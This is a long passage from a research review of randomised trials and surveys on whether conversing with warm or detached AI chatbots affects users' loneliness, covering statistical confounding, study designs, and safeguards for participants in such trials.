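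The researchers gave Sam a warm persona, telling it to "listen actively and show empathy" and to act as a supportive friend, according to 404 Media. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day with their partner. They completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

Only the students who texted another student were significantly less lonely after two weeks. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the diary did, although UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after a chat with Sam than after writing.

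A lack of expressed sympathy can't explain this result. An analysis of the messages found that Sam showed more empathy and engagement than the human partners did (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). But the students showed far less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot doesn't let them do both.

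That is a plausible explanation, but the trial did not test it, and the human partners differed from Sam in other ways. A fellow student can suggest going to a party or a study group. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end, so some students may have felt less lonely because they had made a friend. The pairs also met briefly in person before texting, which may have helped them trust each other.

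The trial also doesn't rule out a benefit from the chatbot. Gizmodo reports that the chatbot group showed some improvement too. With about 99 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.40 SD between the Sam and diary groups, or 0.24 SD if first and last scores correlated at 0.8. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and they were surrounded by people their age. UBC Psychology quotes the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, as saying that a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

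*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on more than six days a week, which the researchers checked with time-stamped screenshots. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their own ratings of how the activity affected their relationships.

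The one significant difference was in the desire for company. After one week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support and company, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and no longer significant after three. The chatbot could have made people more interested in others or left a need unmet. The trial does not show which, because the questions did not ask whom people wanted to talk to.

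### Does seeing a chatbot as human-like change its effect?

Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result does not show a process that affects some people more than others. In their account, people who want company are more likely to see a chatbot as human-like, and seeing it that way makes the conversations affect their relationships more. If this is right, a persona that claims feelings would have stronger effects than one that is kind but openly describes itself as software.

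They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. First they estimated how strongly the desire for company on day 1 predicted seeing Replika as human-like (0.54). Then they estimated how strongly seeing it as human-like predicted the reported impact on relationships (0.30). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.33)

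The total link between desire for company and reported impact was 0.29, so a little over half of it passed through human-likeness.

Some word-game players also attributed human qualities to their games, and those who did reported a greater impact on their relationships. The coefficient was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Wordle is unlikely to affect friendships by seeming human, so part of the pattern may come from people who rate everything highly. Only the first step, from wanting company to seeing human qualities, was specific to the chatbot.

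The measure of impact also did not distinguish harmful effects from helpful ones. Participants rated the effect on their relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the analysis used the distance from the neutral score of 4, so a 2 and a 6 counted equally. When the researchers took direction into account, people who saw Replika as more human-like reported more helpful effects. But they did not score differently on the 18-item scale of social health. Their belief that Replika was helping may have been wrong, or the help may have been too small for a trial of this size to detect.

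The trial provides little sign that Replika was habit-forming for people who had not sought it out. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using Replika, while 62% of the word-game group said they had continued playing. People who choose a companion app may behave very differently.

### Talking to AI about personal matters every day

The largest trial, reported in the CESifo research network's working paper *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. The economists who ran it asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

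Participants chose their own chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat, and talked with it about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns. The control group carried on as usual, including any existing use of AI. The trial therefore compares additional personal conversations with AI against people's ordinary habits, not AI use against no AI use. Participants kept their own count of the days on which they had such a conversation. The researchers never saw what anyone wrote, and nobody knows how warm, sycophantic or accurate the replies were.

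At the end of the month, the group assigned to talk to AI was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family. But they rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the control group did.

The paper's abstract does not give the size of the effects, which may have been small. The analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), set a target of 8,000 people completing the study, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

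The plan set out two pairs of competing predictions. Personal conversations might help people put their worries into words or encourage rumination (going over the same problems without resolving them). They might also prepare people to deal with friends and family or replace contact with them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in each pair. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

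But the trial had no group that kept a diary instead of using the AI, so a month of thinking about their worries might explain the result, rather than the AI itself. The British trial is consistent with this explanation. People assigned to discuss their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, and the assistants' warmth was balanced across the two groups. The instruction to talk about concerns may therefore matter more than the assistant's manner.

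Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and some may have expected AI to be bad for them. Such expectations could bias an answer about loneliness more easily than a count of dinners eaten alone, so the dinner result makes the loneliness result more credible. The count still depends on participants' memory and honesty.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a much smaller study by Chandra and colleagues, which had a similar design but a more mixed result. The researchers asked 89 people to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

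Personal conversations with AI could still be worthwhile if they led to good decisions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with 2,302 British adults matched to the population. Participants in the advice group talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 60% did so even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to the same article.

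The summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that long-term wellbeing did not differ significantly between people who received advice and people who had a casual conversation instead. Because both groups had a conversation, this comparison isolates the value of the advice but can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Even good advice from a single session may also be too little to improve a career or a marriage within two weeks.

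The high rate of compliance matters especially for warm assistants because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. If most people act on an assistant's advice, some of its errors will affect their lives, and measuring loneliness after a month might not capture those effects.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports a trial that took AI away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, by 0.10 SD (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19).

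Participants who took the break also had more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD). In short daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Time spent working, emotional state and general wellbeing did not differ significantly. Better mood alone is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it would probably have raised all their scores.

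Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Since few people used AI mainly for company, the social changes probably came from asking other people for everyday help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Such exchanges may lead to a longer conversation, unlike a quick answer from a program.

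This explanation is based partly on what people wrote at the end of the break. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. Only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The estimate for loneliness is fragile because the researchers had planned a sample size to detect an effect three times as large. They had also planned to compare starting and final scores, but their main analysis used all five surveys and adjusted for demographic characteristics. They disclose the change and report that an analysis closer to the plan, weighted to correct for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. That supports the estimate, but it doesn't establish that the result would have been statistically significant under the original plan.

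Money could have contributed as well, because a person expecting the $80 bonus for completing the break may be readier to meet a friend for dinner. (OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.)

Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. It is unclear what sustained it. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. People for whom the break had gone well may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

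### Why the results conflict

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured loneliness at different times and against different alternatives.

| Trial | Comparison | When researchers measured loneliness | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Immediately afterwards | Lower |
| Li, new students | One-sentence diary | Day 15 | No detectable difference |
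| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika | Word games | Weekly for three weeks | No detectable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues, France | Usual habits | After about four weeks | Higher |
| Two-week break | Giving up AI | During the break and two weeks later | Higher among those who kept using AI |

Timing probably explains much of the conflict. People feel less alone for a while after a friendly chat, and a questionnaire completed then will reflect that feeling. One completed weeks later also reflects whether their friends have called or anyone has invited them out. The student trial and the French experiment are persuasive evidence for this because each found a pleasant short-term experience and a disappointing long-term result in the same group.

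The choice of control group also matters. In the 15-minute experiment, the change in loneliness was 11.7 points better in the chatbot group than in the group that did nothing. But 4.9 of those points arose because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier. Few people normally spend their time that way, so the comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit. Osmonbekov mentions a fall in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York chatbot programme, but this is even weaker evidence because it was reported without a comparison group.

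Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. If daily chatbot use raised loneliness by 0.10 SD, a trial the size of the student or Replika trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it, even if first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8. The lack of a significant effect in those trials therefore doesn't rule out a small harm like the one the French researchers may have found.

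New and habitual users may also respond differently. The Replika trial introduced people to a product that most of them later dropped, while the two-week break experiment interrupted established routines. In the break experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not more among people who used it for more minutes a day. Perhaps people take months to stop asking colleagues for help and rely on ChatGPT instead. But the researchers did not assign how long anyone had used ChatGPT, and early adopters differ from other people in many ways, so the difference may have another cause.

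These results don't show that warmth causes the harm. The French participants picked their own assistants, and the people who took a break had mostly used theirs for work. If AI makes people lonelier because they stop asking each other for things like recipes, a detached assistant will have the same effect as a warm one. So although the British trial found that warmth made almost no difference, both versions could still have left people slightly lonelier than they would have been without an assistant.

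## Year-long surveys and usage data, and the problem of confounding

The trials described so far assigned people to a chatbot for about a month at most. Surveys have followed chatbot users for up to a year, and company records cover millions of conversations. But these users choose which chatbot to use and how much, so their use may be correlated with loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

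### How a harmless persona can look harmful

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 300 of whom are lonely. Users can choose a warm version or a detached one, and the choice has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Lonely people find warmth more appealing, so 60% of them choose the warm version, compared with 30% of the others.

| | Warm version | Detached version |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 180 | 120 |
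| Not lonely | 210 | 490 |
| Share who are lonely | 46% | 20% |

A survey of these users would show loneliness to be more than twice as common among those who used the warm version, although the persona caused none of the difference. Users chose their own group, which researchers call self-selection. This is also reverse causation, because loneliness led to the choice of persona.

A confounder such as night-shift work could produce the same figures. Night shifts might cut people off from their friends and also leave them awake when only a chatbot is available to talk.

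Self-selection can hide real harm as well as make a harmless persona look harmful. If cheerful, sociable people are the first to try a warm persona, its users may look less lonely than average even if it is making them lonelier.

Measuring loneliness at the start helps researchers account for this confounding. Suppose that, whichever version they use, 70% of users who start out lonely are still lonely after a year, and 10% of the others have become lonely. Overall, 38% of the warm group and 22% of the detached group are now lonely, because a larger share of the warm group started out lonely. The gap disappears when researchers compare only users who started out lonely, since 70% of them are still lonely in both groups.

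This works only if the first survey measured loneliness accurately. Suppose it misclassified a fifth of the lonely users and a fifth of the others. Among the people it recorded as lonely, 56% of those with the warm version would be lonely a year later, compared with 40% of those with the detached one. The gap would return because, among the people recorded as lonely, a larger share of those with the warm version really were lonely at the start.

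### Comparing people with their own past

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over a year. Half lived in the UK and the rest in the US, Canada and Australia, and 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Participants reported how often in the previous four months they had used chatbots socially, including for regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

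People who used chatbots more in this way reported more emotional isolation in the next survey, which measured it with a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, people who were worse off socially went on to use chatbots more.

Researchers often study such two-way links with a cross-lagged model. If L is loneliness, U is chatbot use and t is the number of the survey, the model consists of two equations:

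L(t+1) = a × L(t) + b × U(t) + error

U(t+1) = c × U(t) + d × L(t) + error

The coefficient b shows whether people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. The coefficient d shows whether lonelier people go on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict.

In this simple form, the model mixes changes within a person with lasting differences between people. A shy person may always be lonelier and use chatbots more than others. If one survey catches them in a good week, their chatbot use is still a sign of their usual loneliness, so b can look like an effect of the chatbot.

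A stricter version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual levels of loneliness and use and subtracts them:

l(t) = L(t) − the person's usual loneliness

u(t) = U(t) − the person's usual use

It then fits the same two equations to l and u. Now b shows whether people are lonelier than usual at the next survey after using a chatbot more than usual. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant during the study, such as temperament or a difficult childhood.

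Causes that change during the year can still confound the results. Someone whose close friend gradually drifts away might use a chatbot more in March and feel isolated by July. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as moving, breaking up and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, a break-up tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so break-ups probably do not explain the link between the two. Accounting for major events would not rule out a gradual loss of friends as the cause.

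If a chatbot affects people within days and the effect fades within weeks, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it.

The stricter model also has greater data requirements, including at least three surveys. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* had three, but the random-intercept version did not reach a stable solution. In the simple version, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness.

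Folk and Dunn's measures may have disagreed for two reasons. The broader measure was more stable, which left less change for chatbot use to predict, so it may have missed a real effect. But a single question usually contains more error, and error in the starting measure can leave confounding behind, as in the example above. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is fairly consistent, but their evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on one question.

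### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where people chat with invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and mentors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of its American users once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). The 12% who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had wellbeing roughly half a standard deviation lower than the others (a coefficient of −0.48, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.25). The difference was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or shared more personal information with them.

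People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and they also tended to have lower wellbeing. As in the worked example, companionship use could therefore be linked to lower wellbeing even if the chatbots had no effect on it. Adjusting for the number of contacts would solve only part of the problem, because two people with three close friends each can differ greatly in how lonely they are.

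Overall, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. The intensity scale covers time spent chatting, but it also includes pride in telling others about using the chatbots. Happy people may express more pride in whatever they do. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that wellbeing was high among intensive users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful. The same article quotes Diyi Yang, the research group's leader, as saying many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. A one-time survey cannot show that they would have felt less lonely without it.

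The group's follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, comes closer to answering that question. It surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and the researchers counted their later use as zero.

How intensely people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for starting wellbeing and later use (−0.03, p = 0.509). The same was true of companionship use and self-disclosure. The researchers did find small indirect links. People who used chatbots 1 SD more intensely at the start used them 0.42 SD more intensely a year later, and each extra SD of later use went with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

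0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The other indirect link ran through time with people. Each extra SD of later use went with 0.17 SD less time spent with others in person, and each extra SD of time in person went with 0.14 SD higher wellbeing:

(−0.17) × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

These results fit the theory that chatbots displace human company, but they are weak evidence for it. Later use, time with people and final wellbeing were all measured in the second survey, so it is unclear which changed first. Even if chatbots had no effect on wellbeing, people who had recently felt low might chat more and go out less. Heavy use would then be correlated with low wellbeing in the second survey, and because habit would link early use to later use, the first multiplication could still give −0.03.

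The displacement link has a further weakness, because the researchers did not ask about time with people in the first survey. Heavy users spent less time with others at the end of the year, but they may have done so all along.

The team tried to address the timing by simulating how much people used chatbots between the surveys, mixing each person's first and second answers in different proportions and adding random noise. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the first answer received more weight. This could mean that recent use matters more than earlier use, or that low wellbeing leads to more use. The simulation can't separate these explanations because it adds no new information about what people did during the year.

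### Missing participants

Only 37% of the original participants returned for the second Character.AI survey. The researchers could not contact most of the others because about 60% of the original sample had become inactive on Prolific, the recruitment site. About nine in ten of the roughly 480 people they could still contact took part.

People who returned for the second survey had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than was typical, and they were more often single. Comparing the averages from the two surveys would therefore be misleading. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes everyone and the second includes only those who returned.

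The team used a two-step Heckman correction. The first step uses each person's answers at the start to predict their chance of returning. The second adds to the wellbeing model a term that is larger for people who returned despite a low predicted chance. This term is meant to capture unmeasured reasons for returning, such as having a lot of spare time, that might also be related to wellbeing.

The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on wellbeing follow a joint bell curve. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is not otherwise related to the outcome. Here that variable was the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. It strongly predicted who came back, but someone who has completed thousands of online tasks may be out of work or spend most days alone at home. If so, the correction could introduce an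 error of its own, particularly in the results on time spent with people.

### What ChatGPT's records add

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on memory or on people returning for a second survey. Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations with automatic classifiers and received 4,076 responses to a short survey. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months, each of whom had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

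Even in this group, most people showed a given emotional sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer over time, though a minority showed them more often. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the group on an unusually busy day and many would have returned to more ordinary habits whatever ChatGPT did.

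People who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also expressed more affection toward it and sought more support from it. This comparison covered only about 400 people, but it suggests that the classifiers and the survey detected some of the same behaviour. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, which was at first the only way to use voice mode.

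The records can't show how any of this affected people's lives. The survey mostly asked how users saw ChatGPT. An increase in affectionate messages might be due to the model's behaviour or to a bereavement, and Phang and colleagues say they had too little information about users to tell.

One result comes close to comparing personas. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that tell it how to respond, and emotional signs were about as common among heavy users who had written them as among those who had not. But custom instructions can ask for either affection or shorter answers, so the result does not separate warm assistants from detached ones.

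### Surveys that point in other directions

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier and, through that, to have lower wellbeing. The link did not appear in changes over the six months. The study suggests that the effects may be short-lived. Another possible explanation is that lonely people ask ChatGPT more questions but don't become lonelier as a result.

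In the same study, using ChatGPT for programming did predict a decline in wellbeing, and loneliness did not explain it. Help with code seems unlikely to make people unhappy. Pressure at work could lead to both more programming and lower wellbeing, or the link could be due to chance, since the study examined seven kinds of use. If using ChatGPT for companionship predicted a similar decline, that would look more like an effect of the chatbot, but a confounding factor or chance could explain it too.

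Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, studied dependence over a longer period. A year after the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, they surveyed its participants again, and 114 of the 149 responded. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI now had higher scores for problematic use. This association held for social motives (a coefficient of 0.33), escape from problems (0.31), and even practical motives such as finding information (0.20).

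Suh and colleagues found that emotional use of AI accounted for most of this link, and frequency of use for much less. The supposed intermediate step again came from the same survey as the outcome, which the researchers acknowledge. The questions also overlapped, so a strong link between emotional use and problematic use was likely from the start. Emotional use meant using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and the scale for problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

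Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not measure it at the start, so some of the seven may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

Unlike the other surveys, the follow-up compares people who were originally assigned to different amounts of social chatbot use. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, dependence or problematic use after correction for multiple tests. The group assigned to chat was somewhat lonelier, but this difference was significant only before the correction (p = 0.024). With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, a difference had to be at least about 0.54 SD for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a lasting effect of ordinary size.

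*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou and found the opposite of the Character.AI results. The 168 who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-item loneliness scale (95% interval 0.9 to 1.5), after adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few social contacts and 0.7 among those with many.

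AI companionship may really help older people who have little company. But the survey took place at one time, and people who had tried an AI companion and found it useless had probably stopped using it, so they weren't counted as users. Among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The same data can make AI companionship look helpful or harmful, depending on whether a researcher compares users with non-users or dependent users with other users.

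### Better evidence without a full trial

These surveys compare people who use chatbots more or less, or for different purposes. None compares a warm persona with a detached one, and a person can seek companionship from a fairly impersonal assistant. More participants would not fix this. Researchers need situations in which something other than users' own preferences changes the persona.

They can analyse such situations by comparing changes in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

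effect = (after − before in the affected group) − (after − before in the comparison group)

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Reddit posts. The researchers identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first joined a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. Replika users began to use more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and also more about grief and other people.

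The method assumes that, without Replika, the language of both groups would have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because people may look for an AI companion just as their lives start to go wrong. The date each person started using Replika is also uncertain, since someone might use it for months before posting about it. Joining a forum where others discuss their loneliness could itself change what a person writes.

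A sudden change to an assistant's default persona would be more informative, because users don't choose when it happens. Suppose average loneliness among the assistant's users falls from 2.20 to 2.15 in the three months after it becomes warmer, while loneliness among users of a rival product falls from 2.25 to 2.22. The estimated effect is −0.05 − (−0.03), or −0.02 points. This estimate again assumes that loneliness would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and that nothing else about either product changed at the same time. A new model usually differs in abilities as well as tone, so a company would have to change the persona alone. Researchers should also keep surveying people who leave because they dislike the new version.

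Some users may grieve for the old persona, and a short follow-up would mix that reaction with the effects of the new one.

Companies often release updates in stages, so at each stage researchers can compare people who have received the new persona with people who are still waiting for it. The order of release must be unrelated to how loneliness would have changed anyway. If the company starts with its most enthusiastic users or with countries where winter is beginning, the comparison will be biased. Choosing the order at random solves this and turns the release into a trial. The trial ends when the last group gets the update, so a study of effects over six months needs at least six months between the first group and the last. People who already have the persona make poor controls for those who have just received it, because their loneliness may still be changing in response to it.

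When users can choose their persona, a company can invite a random selection of them to try another one. Suppose that 30% of those invited switch to a warm persona, compared with 5% of the rest, and that the invited group ends up 0.02 SD lonelier. Everyone in the invited group counts, including those who ignored the message. The effect on people who switched because of the invitation is then

0.02 ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.08 SD

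This calculation assumes that the invitation affects loneliness only by getting people to switch. A message saying that the user seems lonely might upset them whether or not they accept, so the wording should be neutral. The calculation also assumes that the invitation does not put off anyone who would otherwise have switched. The result applies only to people who switch because they were invited, and they may differ from people who would seek out a warm assistant themselves.

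Random invitations require very large samples because most people ignore them. With these rates of switching, an effect of 0.10 SD on the people who switch produces a difference of only 0.025 SD between the invited and uninvited groups. Detecting that takes about 25,000 people in each group if the analysis doesn't adjust for starting scores. A large company could easily send that many invitations, but it would also need everyone in both groups to answer a loneliness questionnaire months later.

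## Protecting the people who take part

If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applied, a company that compared two personas among 50,000 of its users would probably include about 75 who were already strongly attached to the assistant. Researchers most need data on these users, but also have the most reason to leave them out, because the trial could deepen the attachment it measures, and a distressed participant given the detached version might get little more than a list of local clubs.

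Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue that studies with more scientific value also raise more serious ethical problems. If a study lasts long enough for participants to form a bond, breaking that bond hurts them. Questionnaires may also contribute to the bond, because repeated questions about closeness encourage people to put into words a commitment they might not otherwise have formed. A trial could test this by giving half of each group the attachment questions only at the end.

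The British trial had approval from a review process at the UK AI Security Institute and from an Oxford ethics committee. Its safeguards are a good starting point, but a trial with longer or unlimited conversations would need more.

### Consent that does not reveal the hypothesis

Participants need to know that they will talk to software, how it might affect them and who will read the conversations, but they don't need to know that the researchers are comparing warmth with detachment. The consent form could say that the assistant has several versions, that some people grow attached and find it hard when access ends, and that others find the conversations unhelpful or upsetting. This covers the main risks of every version without revealing which one a person has.

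Some researchers withhold more information at the start. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that the chatbot would mimic human behaviour and that researchers might analyse their logs, but not that the chatbot followed planned conversational strategies. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, then let people withdraw their data. Researchers can keep a hypothesis from participants until the debriefing, but they must disclose any known risk beforehand.

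A persona that claims feelings or a past can mislead people even when the consent form is accurate. *Collective Voice* (2025) tested a chatbot that spoke as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder, and told participants beforehand that the chatbot's experience was simulated. Telling people this may weaken a warm persona's effect, but a company that intends to be honest with its customers needs to know the effect on people who have been told.

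Khan and Blagrove also point out that consent given before a bond forms cannot cover breaking it. They recommend asking for consent again before any phase that involves separation. Participants must be free to refuse, and pay can make that harder. The British trial paid bonuses for completed weeks, which helps retention but could also keep people in the study when they feel worse. Researchers can reduce this pressure by paying the bonus to people who stop chatting to protect their wellbeing but still answer the questionnaires.

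### What screening loses

*Beyond Her* (2026), a 14-day study of role-play companions, excluded people with prior medical or psychological diagnoses. It also gave participants a psychologist's contact details and let them pause at any time. Excluding people protects them during the study, but it can produce a falsely reassuring result. Suppose a warm persona makes a vulnerable tenth of users 0.30 SD lonelier and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect would be 0.03 SD in a trial of everyone and zero in a trial that excluded the vulnerable tenth. A company might then release the persona to all its users, including the kind of people the trial excluded.

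Screening people by diagnosis is also a crude way to judge risk. It excludes someone who recovered from depression ten years ago but admits someone whose partner died last month.

A narrower rule would exclude only people in immediate danger, such as those with current suicidal intent or symptoms of psychosis, and researchers would put them in touch with help. Lonely and moderately depressed people could take part in small batches under closer supervision, after the first results from lower-risk participants had come in. *Collective Voice* worked with people who had eating disorders, and two of its authors monitored the conversations every day.

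### The same crisis response in every version

If a participant writes that they want to die, the reply should not depend on which persona the assistant has been given. A separate program should read only the user's messages and check each one before the assistant answers. When it detects a risk of suicide or violence, it should alert a trained member of staff and replace the answer with a fixed text that asks whether the person is safe and gives emergency and helpline numbers. In a trial with a steering vector, this text has to come from outside the steered model, because that model may stay cold whatever a distressed participant writes.

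Participants should see the fixed text when they enrol. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that this practice became part of the dispute over GPT-4o, which was at the centre of a user campaign. Someone who has just confided something painful could easily mistake an unexplained change of voice for rejection.

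Most distress falls short of a crisis, and the detached version needs a minimum standard for responding to it too. It should at least acknowledge what the person has said and mention other sources of support. This narrows the contrast between the versions slightly, but a detached assistant that ignored distress would be unfit for release anyway.

People share more with warm assistants, so the crisis text will probably interrupt the warm group more often. Researchers should report the number of interruptions in each group and keep the interrupted participants in the analysis.

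### Monitoring

During every conversation in the British trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only for technical problems. If everyone who suffered serious harm would have pressed it, then because none of the 1,996 participants reported any, the true rate of serious harm would be below about 0.15% (3 ÷ 1,996, the usual approximation for a 95% upper limit when there are no cases).

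But a button suits sudden events, such as a cruel reply. A person who is gradually dropping their friends has no obvious moment to press it, and may enjoy every conversation. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. The 9% who left before the end were also never asked.

Human review can find some of what the button misses. The British participants rated about 37,500 conversations over 20 weekdays, or nearly 1,900 a day. Reading them all, at two minutes each, would take about 63 hours a day. If a classifier flagged 2% of them, one person could read those in an hour and a quarter. Staff should also read a small random sample of the rest to see what the classifier misses.

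A trial can use questionnaires to identify participants who need help. On the PHQ-4, for example, a score of 9 or more out of 12 counts as severe. A clinician could call anyone whose score rises by at least 3 points to 9 or more. The clinician should discuss with the participant whether to stop the chats rather than cut them off, since suddenly losing access might worsen the participant's distress.

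### Stopping rules

A team that has spent a year preparing a trial will be reluctant to end it early, so it should set the conditions for stopping before the trial starts. An independent board should apply those conditions, because the researchers should not see results by group while the trial is running.

Suppose that a trial has 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that the board counts how many have deteriorated seriously by the PHQ-4 rule. With W cases in the warm group and D in the detached group, it could pause the trial if

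|W − D| ÷ √(W + D) ≥ 2

With 45 warm cases and 30 detached ones, the result is 15 ÷ √75, or 1.7, and the trial continues. With 50 and 30, it is 20 ÷ √80, or 2.2, and the trial pauses. The rule ignores the sign of the difference because either version could be the harmful one.

If the board checks weekly for four weeks, it has roughly a 12% chance of pausing a trial in which the versions are equally safe. Raising the threshold to 2.36 would cut this to about 5%. The lower threshold is still reasonable if a pause leads to a review rather than automatically ending the trial.

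The rule can't detect harm that is equal in both groups. To detect that, the board needs an estimate of how many cases to expect, ideally from a group without a chatbot. If it expected 60 cases in total and found 80, the excess would be 20 ÷ √60, or 2.6 standard errors, which also justifies a pause.

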